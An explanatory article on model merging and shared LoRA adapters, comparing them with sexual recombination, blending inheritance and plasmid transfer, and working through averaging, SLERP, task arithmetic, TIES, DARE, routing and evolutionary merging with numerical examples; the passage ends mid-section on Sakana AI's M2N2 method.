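# Model merging and shared adapters as recombination among AI lineages

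## What do merging and adapter sharing have in common with sex and gene transfer?

Model merging makes a new AI model by combining the weights of several existing ones, usually without further training. In adapter sharing, a developer publishes a small set of trained weights that other people attach to their own copies of the same model. Either way, one group's model can gain a skill that only another group trained for. Biologists have studied a similar problem for about a century, namely what happens in a population whose members inherit material from more than one source. Several researchers now apply the biologists' theory to populations of AI models.

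### Weights, families and lineages

A neural network is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Large language models have billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs come closer to what the trainer wants. The expensive first stage, pretraining, uses a huge general collection of text and produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on far fewer examples, chosen for a purpose such as solving equations or holding a polite conversation. Because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, the resulting model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining.

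*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the descendants of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, which held 1.86 million at the time. The base model had eighteen children, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantizations, copies that store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, and one had many more than the other. The whole family tree contained 147 models over five generations.

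Those 147 models make up a model family, which is a base model and all the models descended from it. A lineage is one line of descent within a family, in which each model comes from the one before. A trait is any measurable skill or disposition that a descendant can inherit, such as accuracy at arithmetic or a tendency to refuse to help with a crime.

Laufer and colleagues also tested whether related models resemble each other, as biological relatives do. In place of DNA, they compared each model's metadata, a short record of its licence, languages, task and so on. Models in the same family had more in common than models picked at random. But siblings, two fine-tunes of the same parent, were on average more alike than parent and child. Asexual descent with random changes would produce the opposite, because one set of changes separates a child from its parent and two sets separate it from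 its sibling. The likely explanation is that developers keep making the same changes, such as moving to more permissive licences and narrowing a multilingual model's declared languages to English. Because metadata are labels that people attach to models, the finding describes what developers do and doesn't show how faithfully a skill passes down through the weights.

### Two parents, or one borrowed part

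Every model in the Granite tree has a single parent. Some descendants of Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI, have more than one, because users have repeatedly merged models within the family. In *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) started with three Mistral-7B descendants: one tuned to follow instructions, one for mathematics and one for conversation. They merged these in pairs, added the offspring to the pool and merged again.

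This is possible because all three models have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so each weight in one corresponds to a weight in the others. In the simplest kind of merge, each of the child's weights is the average of its parents' corresponding weights. Suppose a weight is 0.30 in the base model, and mathematical training raises it to 0.50 while conversational training leaves it unchanged. The child's weight is 0.40, which keeps half of the change from mathematical training. Half the change may not give half the skill, because a network's output doesn't depend on its weights in such a simple way. Since the child has the same size and shape as its parents, it can also become a parent. Hu and colleagues note that software toolkits have made merging easy enough for people with limited expertise.

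An adapter leaves the base model unchanged. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the most common kind and gave it its name, short for "low-rank adaptation". The developer freezes the base model's weights, trains a small additional set, and adds the effect of that set to the frozen weights whenever the model runs. NVIDIA puts the trained part at about 1% of the parameters. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, likens the base model to a shared textbook and the adapter to one specialist's notes in the margin. Anyone who has the base model needs only the adapter, and can remove it or swap it for another. *LoRA* presented this as an efficient way for companies to serve many tasks from one model. It also means that developers can share a trained skill as a small file, separately from the base model.

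Merging and adapter sharing overlap in practice. Developers can average two adapters made for the same base model just as they average two whole models, and most of Gilestro's merged language models were made by averaging adapters. The important distinction for inheritance is whether a model receives the borrowed weights in full. Attaching a single adapter gives the model all of the change that the adapter's maker trained, while averaging that adapter with two others gives the model a third of it.

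### How inheritance sets the pace of a trait

When a bacterium divides, each daughter cell receives a copy of the parent's genome, with occasional copying errors, or mutations. Under this asexual descent, a useful mutation spreads only as fast as the descendants of the cell in which it arose can outgrow the rest of the population.

Suppose that one cell acquires a mutation for tolerating heat and an unrelated cell acquires one for digesting a new sugar. No descendant can inherit both. The two lineages compete, one dies out, and its mutation has to occur again in the surviving lineage, which takes about a million births if the mutation occurs once in a million. Losses are just as hard to repair. Once every member of an asexual population has lost a working gene, no copy remains from which to restore it, so damage accumulates in one direction only, which geneticists call Muller's ratchet.

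Recombination makes offspring from the inherited material of two or more parents, so it can combine useful traits from different parents without waiting for one lineage to evolve them all. Suppose each parent carries one copy of every gene and passes on each gene independently with a chance of one half. If one parent tolerates heat and the other digests sugar, a quarter of their offspring will, on average, have both traits after a single generation. The resulting faster adaptation is called the Fisher-Muller effect, after the geneticists Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller. Recombination can also break up good combinations. When the value of one gene depends on which others accompany it, two well-adapted parents can have offspring that are less well adapted than either.

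All this assumes that a gene is passed on whole or not at all. Before Mendel's work became known, many naturalists believed in blending inheritance, in which offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that this was a problem for Darwin's theory. A rare advantage would lose half its strength at every cross with an ordinary mate, so after five crosses only a thirty-second of it would remain, too little for natural selection to act on. Mendel's discrete units solved the problem in biology. It returns with model merging, as Gilestro argues, because merging by averaging resembles blending inheritance more than it resembles sex.

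Bacteria can also acquire genes from cells that are not their parents. Rocha's *From Trading Genes to Crafting New Tricks* describes horizontal gene transfer as the set of processes that move genetic information between individuals, and credits it with many microbial adaptations, including adaptations to antimicrobial drugs. The genes often travel on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that is separate from the main chromosome and copies itself independently. Many plasmids can pass from one cell to another on contact. If the plasmid carries a gene for antibiotic resistance, the recipient becomes resistant within its own lifetime and passes the plasmid to its daughter cells, and often to neighbouring cells. Donor and recipient need not be close relatives, so a lineage can acquire a trait from another lineage that it would have taken a very long time to evolve, or would never have evolved.

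A developer who wants to combine the mathematical ability of one fine-tuned model with the conversational style of another can start from the mathematical model and train the style in again, given suitable data and computing power. This resembles asexual inheritance, in which a single lineage has to acquire each trait itself. Merging requires only the two published sets of weights, and attaching an adapter requires only a small download. Both avoid the wait for further training, but the developer still has to test whether the traits survive.

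### Who proposed the comparison

Papers on merging used the terms "crossover", "mutation" and "mate choice" before Gilestro wrote about the theory, mostly as names for steps in a search procedure.

Hu and colleagues extended the comparison in 2024 by likening merging to reproduction with two parents, which they illustrated with the evolution of wheat. They also introduced "model kinship", a measure of how similar two models' weight changes from their common base are. In their experiments, merges between closely related models tended to stall, which they compare to inbreeding, while merges between distantly related models were riskier but sometimes produced larger gains. In 2025, Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their analysis of family resemblance so that every model would have at most one parent, and described the resulting trees as akin to asexual reproduction.

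In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Its abstract, which The Living Library reprints, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which success in an open environment decides and human control erodes. It also recommends that those who govern AI "treat model variants as genetic material". According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the paper counts adapters, merges and inherited weights among the ways AI systems could preserve and recombine useful changes, and it compares borrowing ready-made parts to horizontal gene transfer. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the paper overstates how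 close a dangerous Darwinian regime is, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) reject that charge in *Reply to Boudry*.

Gilestro's framework, from September 2026, is the most systematic of the four. It pairs eleven terms from population genetics with practices in AI development and states whether each pairing rests on a mathematical derivation, a measurement on trained systems or so far only a hypothesis. Merging corresponds to sexual reproduction, and retraining a child model on a single parent's output corresponds to asexual reproduction. In the asexual case, inheritance therefore runs through data, whereas the trees of Laufer and colleagues trace it through weights. Gilestro also tests the comparison experimentally, which the other three do only in part or not at all.

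| Practice | Biological counterpart | What the new model receives | Who draws the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one parent | Asexual descent | The parent's weights, altered by new training | Laufer and colleagues |
| Merging several parents | Sexual recombination | A combination of the parents' weights | Hu and colleagues; Gilestro |
| Attaching a shared adapter | Uptake of a plasmid | A small foreign set of weights on top of an unchanged base | An extension of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's comparison with gene transfer |

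Of these comparisons, the one between adapters and plasmids has the least precedent. Gilestro's list does not include plasmids, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains gene transfer with a different example, an AI system that finds program code it needs and builds it into itself. Still, the comparison extends naturally to adapters, because an adapter is small and separate from the main body of weights, confers a specific ability, and passes between models that are not parent and offspring.

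Fine-tuning also differs from its biological counterpart in that a model's descendants start with everything training put into its weights, whereas a bacterium does not pass on what it has learned. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the press release for the *PNAS* paper, gives this inheritance of acquired traits as one reason AI systems could evolve faster than organisms. A lineage of models can thus change quickly without recombination, so any claim that merging speeds up change has to be tested against fine-tuning alone.

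### Within a family and between families

Whether recombining weights makes traits spread faster is a separate question for models that share a base and for models that do not.

Models fine-tuned from the same base are well suited to merging and adapter sharing. Two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B have the same arrangement of weights and started from the same values, so changing a given weight has roughly the same effect in both. An adapter made for the base fits every copy of it. It is still unclear how much of each parent's skill survives a merge, which parents are compatible, and whether a population that merges does better than one that only fine-tunes.

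Between families, the difficulty starts earlier, because nothing in pretraining determines which of a network's internal units will do which job. Renumbering the units doesn't change what the network computes. Two models from separate pretraining runs may therefore have the same ability in different places, even if they have the same number of weights. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) describes this obstacle as incompatible internal coordinates. Bacteria hardly face it, because nearly all living things use the same genetic code, so a resistance gene from a distant relative still encodes the same protein. Adapters have no such shared code outside their own family.

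Researchers have found ways around this, several of which *GRAFT* (2026) reviews. Trans-LoRA uses the old model and its adapter to train a new adapter on the other base through artificially generated examples. This is a form of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, and it passes on the trait as data. LoRA-X restricts the adapter during its original training so that a calculation can later convert it for a compatible base. *GRAFT* itself uses an adapter from one base as the starting point for further training on another. All three methods take more work than attaching a file, and when a trait is transferred through examples or further training, it is harder to tell how much of its spread is due to the weights.

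## How are the weights of two models combined?

Developers can combine two models from the same family using only arithmetic on their corresponding weights. They can choose among several rules, and the choice determines how much of each parent's training the child inherits. Averaging halves a change that only one of the two parents has, while other rules keep it in full or sometimes drop it.

To show the difference with just three weights, suppose the base model's weights are (1, 1, 1). One developer fine-tunes a copy on one task, producing parent A with weights (1.6, 1, 0.8). Another developer fine-tunes a second copy on a different task, producing parent B with weights (1, 0.5, 1.4). Fine-tuning changed the first weight only in A and the second only in B, and it moved the third in opposite directions. In a real model, a skill depends on many weights at once, so no single weight stands for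 a trait, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Averaging

For n parents with weights θ₁ to θₙ, the plain average is:

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

In the example the child is (1.3, 0.75, 1.1). It keeps half of the 0.6 that A added to the first weight and half of B's cut to the second. On the third weight, A's −0.2 and B's +0.4 partly cancel and average to +0.1. With ten parents, a change that only one carries would shrink to a tenth.

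Developers often train many versions of a model with different settings, keep the best and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead averaged the versions' weights. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, 72 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The best single version classified 80.38% of the test images correctly, compared with 79.97% for the average of all 72. They also built a "greedy soup" by ranking the versions by accuracy on held-out images, adding them to the average one at a time, and keeping each only if that accuracy did not fall. The greedy soup scored 81.03% on ImageNet. On five harder test sets, which included sketches, its mean accuracy was 50.75%, against 47.83% for the best single version.

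All 72 parents had trained on the same task. When training changes every parent's weights in the same way, averaging keeps that change in full and partly cancels the accidental differences between training runs. The soups are therefore good evidence that averaging preserves what the parents have in common, but much weaker evidence about what happens to a skill that only one parent has.

A developer can also give the parents unequal shares, such as 80% for A and 20% for B, or vary the shares from one weight to the next. Fisher-weighted averaging sets the shares for each weight by estimating how much a small change in that weight would change each parent's predictions. If the estimate for the first weight is nine times as large for A as for B, the child's weight is (9 × 1.6 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 1.54, which preserves 90% of A's change. But the estimate requires examples of the kind each parent trained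 on, and someone who has downloaded a stranger's model may not have them.

Averaging has another side effect, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe in a survey of the field. If one pictures a model's weights as an arrow from zero, the average of two arrows that point in different directions is shorter than the parents are on average. In the example the parents' arrows have lengths 2.05 and 1.79, with a mean of 1.92, while the averaged model's arrow has length 1.86. Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, avoids the shrinkage by moving from one parent to the other along an arc instead of a straight line:

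θ = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

Here Ω is the angle between the two arrows and t sets how far along the arc the child lies. The parents in the example are about 29 degrees apart. Halfway between them, each parent has a share of 0.516, and the child is roughly (1.34, 0.77, 1.14), with a length of 1.92. The two shares add up to slightly more than 1, so SLERP also enlarges weights that both parents share. A change found in only one parent still shrinks by about half.

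The example exaggerates the effect. Fine-tuning moves a model so little that the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base point in nearly the same direction, and the arc and the straight line between them almost coincide. This fits Song and Zheng's report that geometric methods like SLERP help less when plain interpolation between the parents already works well. SLERP also takes only two models at a time, and developers usually apply it to each layer separately.

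### Adding and subtracting task vectors

A different approach starts from what each parent changed. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of its base. Parent A's task vector is (0.6, 0, −0.2) and parent B's is (0, −0.5, 0.4). To combine n parents, a developer adds up their task vectors τ₁ to τₙ, multiplies the sum by a scaling factor λ, and adds the result to the base weights θ₀:

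θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

With λ = 1/n, this is the plain average again. With λ = 1, the example gives (1.6, 0.5, 1.2), in which the first two weights have the full changes from A and B. When only one parent has changed a weight, the child inherits a fraction λ of that change, however many parents there are.

Always setting λ to 1 would exaggerate the changes that parents share. If A and B had both raised some weight by 0.4, the full sum would raise it by 0.8, twice as much as either parent's training did. λ should be 0.5 for that weight but 1 for the first weight in the example. Ilharco and colleagues tried different values of λ and chose the one that worked best on held-out examples. Developers can also use an automatic search to choose λ.

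Their experiments tested skills that only one parent had, which the soup experiments did not. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, satellite pictures and handwritten digits, and compared each merged model's accuracy with that of the specialist for the task. Models made from two task vectors reached 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. The best model made from all eight reached 91.2%. Adding task vectors can therefore preserve most of a skill that only one parent had, although more is lost as more parents contribute.

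The same arithmetic works on models that strangers have published. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, tried adding the task vector of each to their own fine-tuned versions of the language model T5, and kept the best. Average accuracy on four text tasks rose from 78.1% to 78.6%, a small gain that required no training data from the other models' makers.

A task vector can also transfer a skill to a related model that has since changed in other ways. Song and Zheng describe a method called Chat Vector, in which developers subtract the weights of an English base model from those of its chat version, then add the difference to a copy of the base that has had further pretraining in another language. The copy can then converse in the new language without further training for conversation. In the three-weight example, the same method adds A's task vector to parent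 B and gives (1.6, 0.5, 1.2), the full sum.

GLADIA's *Model Merging* (2025), an overview from a research lab at Sapienza University of Rome, partly explains why adding two separately trained changes can produce a working model. Training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If each parent took one training step from the base, using all its data, its task vector would be that step, and the sum of the two would be the step that reduces the combined error on both tasks. The scaling factor would set the length of the step. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the match is only approximate. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis from the same lab, *Model Merging* (2026), develops the argument formally and uses it to explain both the success and the limits of task arithmetic.

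Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vectors of different tasks are usually nearly at right angles, except when the tasks are alike, as with two kinds of digit recognition. This also helps merging, because adding a vector at right angles to another does not undo any progress in the other's direction. The task vectors in the example come close to this. A's and B's conflict only on the third weight, and their full sum goes 80% as far in A's direction as A itself did.

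Subtracting A's task vector from the base reverses the change and gives (0.4, 1, 1.2), which should be worse than the base at A's task. Ilharco and colleagues used subtraction to make GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, less abusive. They fine-tuned a copy on toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted that copy's task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on polite comments instead reduced toxic outputs only to 1.8%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect, so the vector's direction mattered.

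Sexual reproduction has no such operation, since no parent contributes the negative of a gene. It also has no equivalent of the analogies that Ilharco and colleagues built from three task vectors. To classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative without labelled examples of them, they started with the task vector for classifying product reviews. They then added the vector from training on the plain text of restaurant reviews and subtracted the vector from training on the plain text of product reviews. A small version of T5 modified this way classified 89.9% of the restaurant reviews correctly, compared with 88.6% after training only on labelled product reviews and 91.1% after training on labelled restaurant reviews.

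### Electing signs and dropping changes at random

No single scaling factor suits both shared and unshared changes. Yadav and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with TIES, which stands for trim, elect sign and merge and treats each weight separately. Song and Zheng set out the procedure in three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest changes, for example the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
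2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative. This is the elected sign.
3. For each weight, average only the changes that have the elected sign, multiply the result by λ, and add it to the base.

Without trimming, the totals in the example are 0.6, −0.5 and 0.2, so the elected signs are plus, minus and plus. Only A has a change with the right sign on the first weight, and only B does on the other two. With λ = 1, the child is (1.6, 0.5, 1.4). If trimming had kept only the single largest change in each task vector, it would also have removed B's +0.4, and the child would have been (1.6, 0.5, 1).

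Unlike averaging, which divides by the total number of parents, TIES divides by the number that changed the weight in the elected direction. A change that only one of ten parents made in that direction therefore reaches the child in full, provided it is large enough to survive trimming and opposing changes do not outweigh it. If two parents share a change of 0.4, the child also gets 0.4. Changes in the losing direction are discarded, as A's −0.2 was. Song and Zheng call the election a majority vote, but their formula uses the sign of the sum, so the size of the changes matters as well as their number. For example, changes of +0.1, +0.1 and −0.4 elect the negative direction because the one large change outweighs the two small ones.

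For a single weight, this is closer to Mendel's discrete units than to blending, because the merged model inherits the winning change and none of the losing one. A skill spread over millions of weights may still be inherited only in part, because its changes can win at some weights and lose at others.

DARE (short for "drop and rescale"), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead deletes each change in a task vector at random with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.5, A's +0.6 on the first weight either disappears or becomes +1.2, so its average over many draws is still +0.6. Suppose one draw keeps A's change to the first weight and B's change to the third, and deletes the other two. Adding the rescaled changes to the base gives (2.2, 1, 1.8), which hardly resembles either parent.

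The method relies on fine-tuning changing many weights. According to Song and Zheng, most of these changes contribute little to the task, so a random sample of them, scaled up appropriately, can replace the full set. Deleting most changes also makes it less likely that both parents will alter the same weight in the merged model. With p = 0.9, two parents' changes to the same weight both survive only 1% of the time. Developers then combine the thinned task vectors using one of the other rules. A skill that depends on many weights should keep close to its original strength, but one that depends on only a few could be lost entirely.

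| Rule | Child in the example | What remains of a change that only one of n parents carries |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (1.3, 0.75, 1.1) | One nth |
| SLERP, halfway | (1.34, 0.77, 1.14) | About half (two parents only) |
| Sum of task vectors, λ = 1 | (1.6, 0.5, 1.2) | All of it |
| TIES without trimming, λ = 1 | (1.6, 0.5, 1.4) | All of it, unless opposing changes outweigh it |
| DARE with p = 0.5, then the sum | (2.2, 1, 1.8) in one draw | Nothing or double, and all of it on average |

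Task arithmetic, the simple rule from 2022, remains the safer default for merging large language models. Song and Zheng credit TIES with substantial improvements over it, especially for more than three parents, but results on language models are less favourable. The survey also reports a 2025 evaluation by Hitit and colleagues, who tested six merging methods on four openly available language models. Only task arithmetic reliably improved performance, and the newer methods often caused marked drops. GLADIA also notes that task arithmetic already works quite well for language models and that more elaborate methods seldom bring double-digit improvements. Conflicts between individual weights, which TIES was designed to resolve, may therefore not be the main reason that merges of language models fail.

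### Combining adapters

A LoRA adapter is a task vector in compressed form. For a weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, the adapter consists of a tall, narrow matrix B, with m rows and r columns, and a short, wide matrix A, with r rows and n columns. (These are the customary letters and have nothing to do with parents A and B.) Multiplying the two gives a matrix of the same size as W₀, which the model adds to the frozen weights:

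W = W₀ + sBA

The number s sets the strength of the change. An adapter has far fewer weights than the matrix it changes because its rank, r, is small. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

The product BA serves as a task vector, so the same rules apply to it. A developer can add the two products in full, which gives W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ (leaving out s), or average them, which gives W₀ + ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) and applies half of each change.

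There is also a shortcut, which is to average the two B matrices, average the two A matrices, and multiply the results. The outcome is again an adapter of rank r, the same size as its parents, whereas the sum of two products usually needs twice the rank. But the shortcut gives a different answer. Shrink every matrix to a single number and suppose the first adapter is 2 × 1 and the second is 1 × 3. The products are 2 and 3, and their average is 2.5. Averaging the factors first gives 1.5 and 2, and the product of those is 3. Multiplying out the brackets shows where the difference comes from:

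½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each parent's own change gets only a quarter of the weighting. The other half goes to the cross products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which nobody trained. In the example, these products are 6 and 1.

The shortcut can even erase a change that both parents share. If one adapter is 2 × 3 and the other is (−2) × (−3), both make the same change, +6, but their averaged factors are 0 and 0, so the merged change is 0. The same product can be factored in many more ways with matrices than with numbers.

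How much it matters whether the factors or the products are averaged depends on where the adapters started. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reprints results that Zhao and colleagues obtained in 2024 by merging adapters for different language tasks. On Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2-7B, averaging the factors gave a mean accuracy of 47.17% over nine tasks, and averaging the products gave 56.84%. The gap was wider on the larger LLaMA-2-13B, at 49.86% against 69.35%. But in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) found that averaging the products was only slightly better for their adapters.

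Lotfi and colleagues attribute their result to the fact that all their adapters came from the same base model and began training with the same initial values. The algebra supports this explanation. Averaging the factors gives exactly the same result as averaging the products if two adapters have the same A matrix, and nearly the same result if their A matrices have stayed close to a shared starting point.

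Measurements by Zhuang and colleagues suggest that adapters stay close to their starting values. On an image-texture task, with a typical training setting, an adapter ended training a distance of 0.45 from its start. Two adapters with nearly the same start ended 0.07 apart, while two with different random starts ended 1.81 apart. Merging adapters with different starts can work badly even when both have learned the same tasks. In pairs trained on the same commonsense-reasoning tasks from different random starts, a child halfway between the two adapters scored only 39%. With a training method that randomly switches off parts of each adapter early on, the halfway child scored 79%. Adapters from unrelated developers are unlikely to have shared starting values, so it is safer to combine their products.

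### Routing among intact adapters

A developer can also avoid mixing altogether. Routing stores every adapter separately and adds a small component, the router, which decides for each input x how much each adapter should contribute. In a common form, which Song and Zheng describe, the output of a layer is

y = W₀x + g₁(x)B₁A₁x + g₂(x)B₂A₂x + …

where the shares g₁(x), g₂(x) and so on add up to 1. When the router gives one adapter a share of 1, the input receives that adapter's whole change and nothing from the others. Applied to the two parents of the example, such a router would use either (1.6, 1, 0.8) or (1, 0.5, 1.4), and never a mixture. A one-parent trait then keeps its full strength, as long as the router recognises the inputs that call for it.

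Lotfi and colleagues compared this with merging on Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, across 256 language tasks. For the main comparison they used ten adapters, each trained on a cluster of similar tasks, and did not give the system the task labels. Merging with equal shares beat a single adapter trained on all 256 tasks, but did worse than every form of ensembling, in which all the adapted models run and the system averages their outputs. Training the shares helped, but not enough to match ensembling. A trained router did better than all of these and came close to an ideal system that always uses the right adapter.

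The router in this experiment could blend several adapters for one input, so the comparison alone does not show that keeping them intact helped. But little of the router's advantage came from blending. Restricting it to one adapter per input, instead of four, changed its error score by only 0.013. For comparison, ensembling with equal shares had an error score of 0.990.

In exchange, the developer has to store every adapter and train the router on examples of the tasks. Lotfi and colleagues note that the router grows with the number of adapters and can have more parameters than the adapters. Song and Zheng add that a badly calibrated router may send everything to one adapter, leaving the rest unused.

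Some adapters in a large collection may be unnecessary, however. Lotfi and colleagues started with 256 adapters, each trained on a single task. For 58 of them, another adapter in the collection did better on that task. With ideal routing, 150 adapters did as well as the full set.

Routing also changes what a later developer can inherit. A merged model is a single set of weights, but a routed system consists of a base, adapters and a router, and anyone who wants the whole combination has to copy all of them. Because the adapters remain separate, a developer can also take just one, at full strength.

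## How does evolutionary model merging work?

Every merging rule has numerical settings that the developer must choose, such as each parent's share, the scaling factor λ or the fraction of changes to keep. Whether a merge works at all can depend on these settings, and many developers choose them by intuition. In evolutionary model merging, a program instead makes many merges with different settings, tests them, and bases the next batch on the ones that did best.

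### The loop

Minut, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Mergenetic*, which presents a software library for the purpose, describe the usual procedure. A developer picks a pool of parent models from one family and a merging rule. The rule's settings, written as a list of numbers, form the recipe, or genotype. The program then works through these steps:

1. Write a batch of random recipes.
2. Merge the parents according to each recipe and give each child a fitness score, such as the share of test questions it answers correctly.
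3. Select the recipes with the best scores.
4. Make new recipes from these by crossover, which combines numbers from two recipes, and mutation, which changes some numbers at random.
5. Return to step 2 for a fixed number of generations, then test the best child on questions that played no part in the selection.

Suppose a recipe lists each of two parents' shares, and the recipes (0.8, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.7) survive a round. Crossover could combine the first share from one recipe with the second share from the other to produce (0.8, 0.7), and mutation could then change that to (0.8, 0.65).

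In this version, only the recipes evolve. The parent models stay the same, so every candidate is their first-generation child. Other versions add the best children to the pool of parents, so lineages of models extend over many generations, as they do in organisms.

### Sakana AI's search for a recipe

The best-known version comes from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) set out to make a model that solves mathematical problems in Japanese. Sakana AI (2024) reports that the team had first tried to merge Japanese and mathematical models by hand but found no good recipe.

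The parents were three descendants of Mistral-7B. Shisa Gamma had further training in Japanese, while WizardMath and Abel had further training in mathematics that was mostly useful in English. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. On 250 test problems, Shisa Gamma scored 9.6%, WizardMath 18.4% and Abel 30.0%.

The first search optimised the mixing weights. Akiba and colleagues combined DARE with TIES and gave each parent two settings, the fraction of its changes to keep and the weight to give them, so a recipe had six numbers. They optimised these with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws a batch of recipes at random from around a central guess, then moves the centre towards the best of the batch and widens the spread in directions that have led to improvement. It does not cross pairs of recipes.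 For six numbers, their formula gives a batch size of nine. After 1,000 trials, or about 110 batches, they took the recipe with the highest fitness, and its child scored 52.0% on the test problems.

The search gave the three parents similar weights that added up to nearly 2. Weights in an average add up to 1, so the search favoured amplifying the parents' changes over diluting them. It also kept a larger fraction of Shisa Gamma's changes than of the others'. Akiba and colleagues suggest that this model's changes were harder to thin out because it had trained on far more text after splitting from the base model.

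The second search left all weights unchanged and looked for a path through the layers of two parents. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, 32 in each of these models. The researchers laid out all 64 layers in order, repeated the sequence three times, and used CMA-ES to switch each of the 192 positions on or off, which allows 2¹⁹² paths. Because a layer may receive input unlike any it received in training, the search also adjusted the scaling of the signal between layers.

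A layer path through Abel and Shisa Gamma scored 36.4%. A path through Shisa Gamma and the child that had scored 52.0% reached 55.2%, but the resulting model had 10 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. It solved eight more of the 250 problems than the smaller child did, which is about as much as chance alone could produce. Layer paths pass on each inherited layer whole, as genes are passed on, but here they improved scores less than blending did.

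The fitness score came from 1,069 translated problems, separate from the 250 test problems. Both sets came from the test portion of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The researchers had tried using the training portion for fitness, but the mathematical parents had already trained on it, so it did not measure their ability accurately. The separation between fitness and testing was less strict for layer paths, where the result depends on which parent comes first. Akiba and colleagues tried every order and reported the best score, which favours lucky results.

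The child beat all its parents by so much because the test required both mathematical skill and answers in Japanese, and no parent combined the two. In a similar experiment with larger models, the researchers found that the mathematical parent often reasoned correctly but answered in English. A child that gives the same answer in Japanese gets credit for a skill its parent already had. WizardMath solves 83.2% of GSM8K problems in English, so the child's 52.0% in Japanese isn't evidence that it is better at mathematics than its parents.

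### What mixing added and what selection added

Akiba and colleagues also tested merges that used settings from a popular tutorial, as well as parent models fine-tuned on the 1,069 problems used to measure fitness. These comparisons help separate the effect of combining models from the effect of choosing among combinations.

| Model | Mixes parents? | Use of the 1,069 problems | Score on the 250 test problems |
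|---|---|---|---|
| Abel, the best parent | No | None | 30.0% |
| TIES with tutorial settings | Yes | None | 4.4% |
| DARE with TIES, tutorial settings | Yes | None | 35.2% |
| WizardMath, fine-tuned with an adapter | No | Training | 43.2% |
| DARE with TIES, evolved settings | Yes | Selection | 52.0% |

Under the same rule, mixing without selection scored 5 points above the best parent, and selection added another 17. Other starting settings would have split the gain differently. The two effects depend on each other, since selection can only choose among the variants that mixing produces.

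When one parent, WizardMath, was fine-tuned on the same problems, it scored 9 points below the evolved merge. Fine-tuning also reduced its general ability in Japanese, lowering its average on a suite of nine Japanese tasks from 60.1 to 55.9, while the merge averaged 70.5. Merging therefore added something that fine-tuning one parent on the fitness data did not, at least with this amount of data.

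In *MERGE³*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) tested selection without a second parent by running their evolutionary search on an Italian model merged with itself. Its accuracy on mathematics in Italian fell. When they merged it with a mathematical model, accuracy rose. They conclude that the gain came from the mathematical model and not from fitting the format of the questions. But the control is weak, because averaging a model with itself in any proportion returns the same model, which leaves little variation to select from.

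Unhelpful parents can also make the merged model worse. When Akiba and colleagues added eight irrelevant models to the pool, including a biomedical one and several for other languages, the search did not exclude them entirely, and the score fell from 50.0% to 40.8%.

### M2N2: split points, competition and attraction

*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), also from Sakana AI, introduces M2N2, a method that evolves the models themselves. A child that performs better than the worst model in the pool replaces it and can then become a parent.

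Each merge combines two parents using a random mixing ratio and a random split point in the list of weights. If the ratio is 90 to 10, each of the child's weights before the split point is 90% parent A's value plus 10% parent B's, and the shares are reversed after it. The next merge splits the list somewhere else, so later descendants can have different mixtures in many stretches of their weights. This resembles the crossing-over of chromosomes, except that each stretch is usually a blend of both parents rather than a copy of one.

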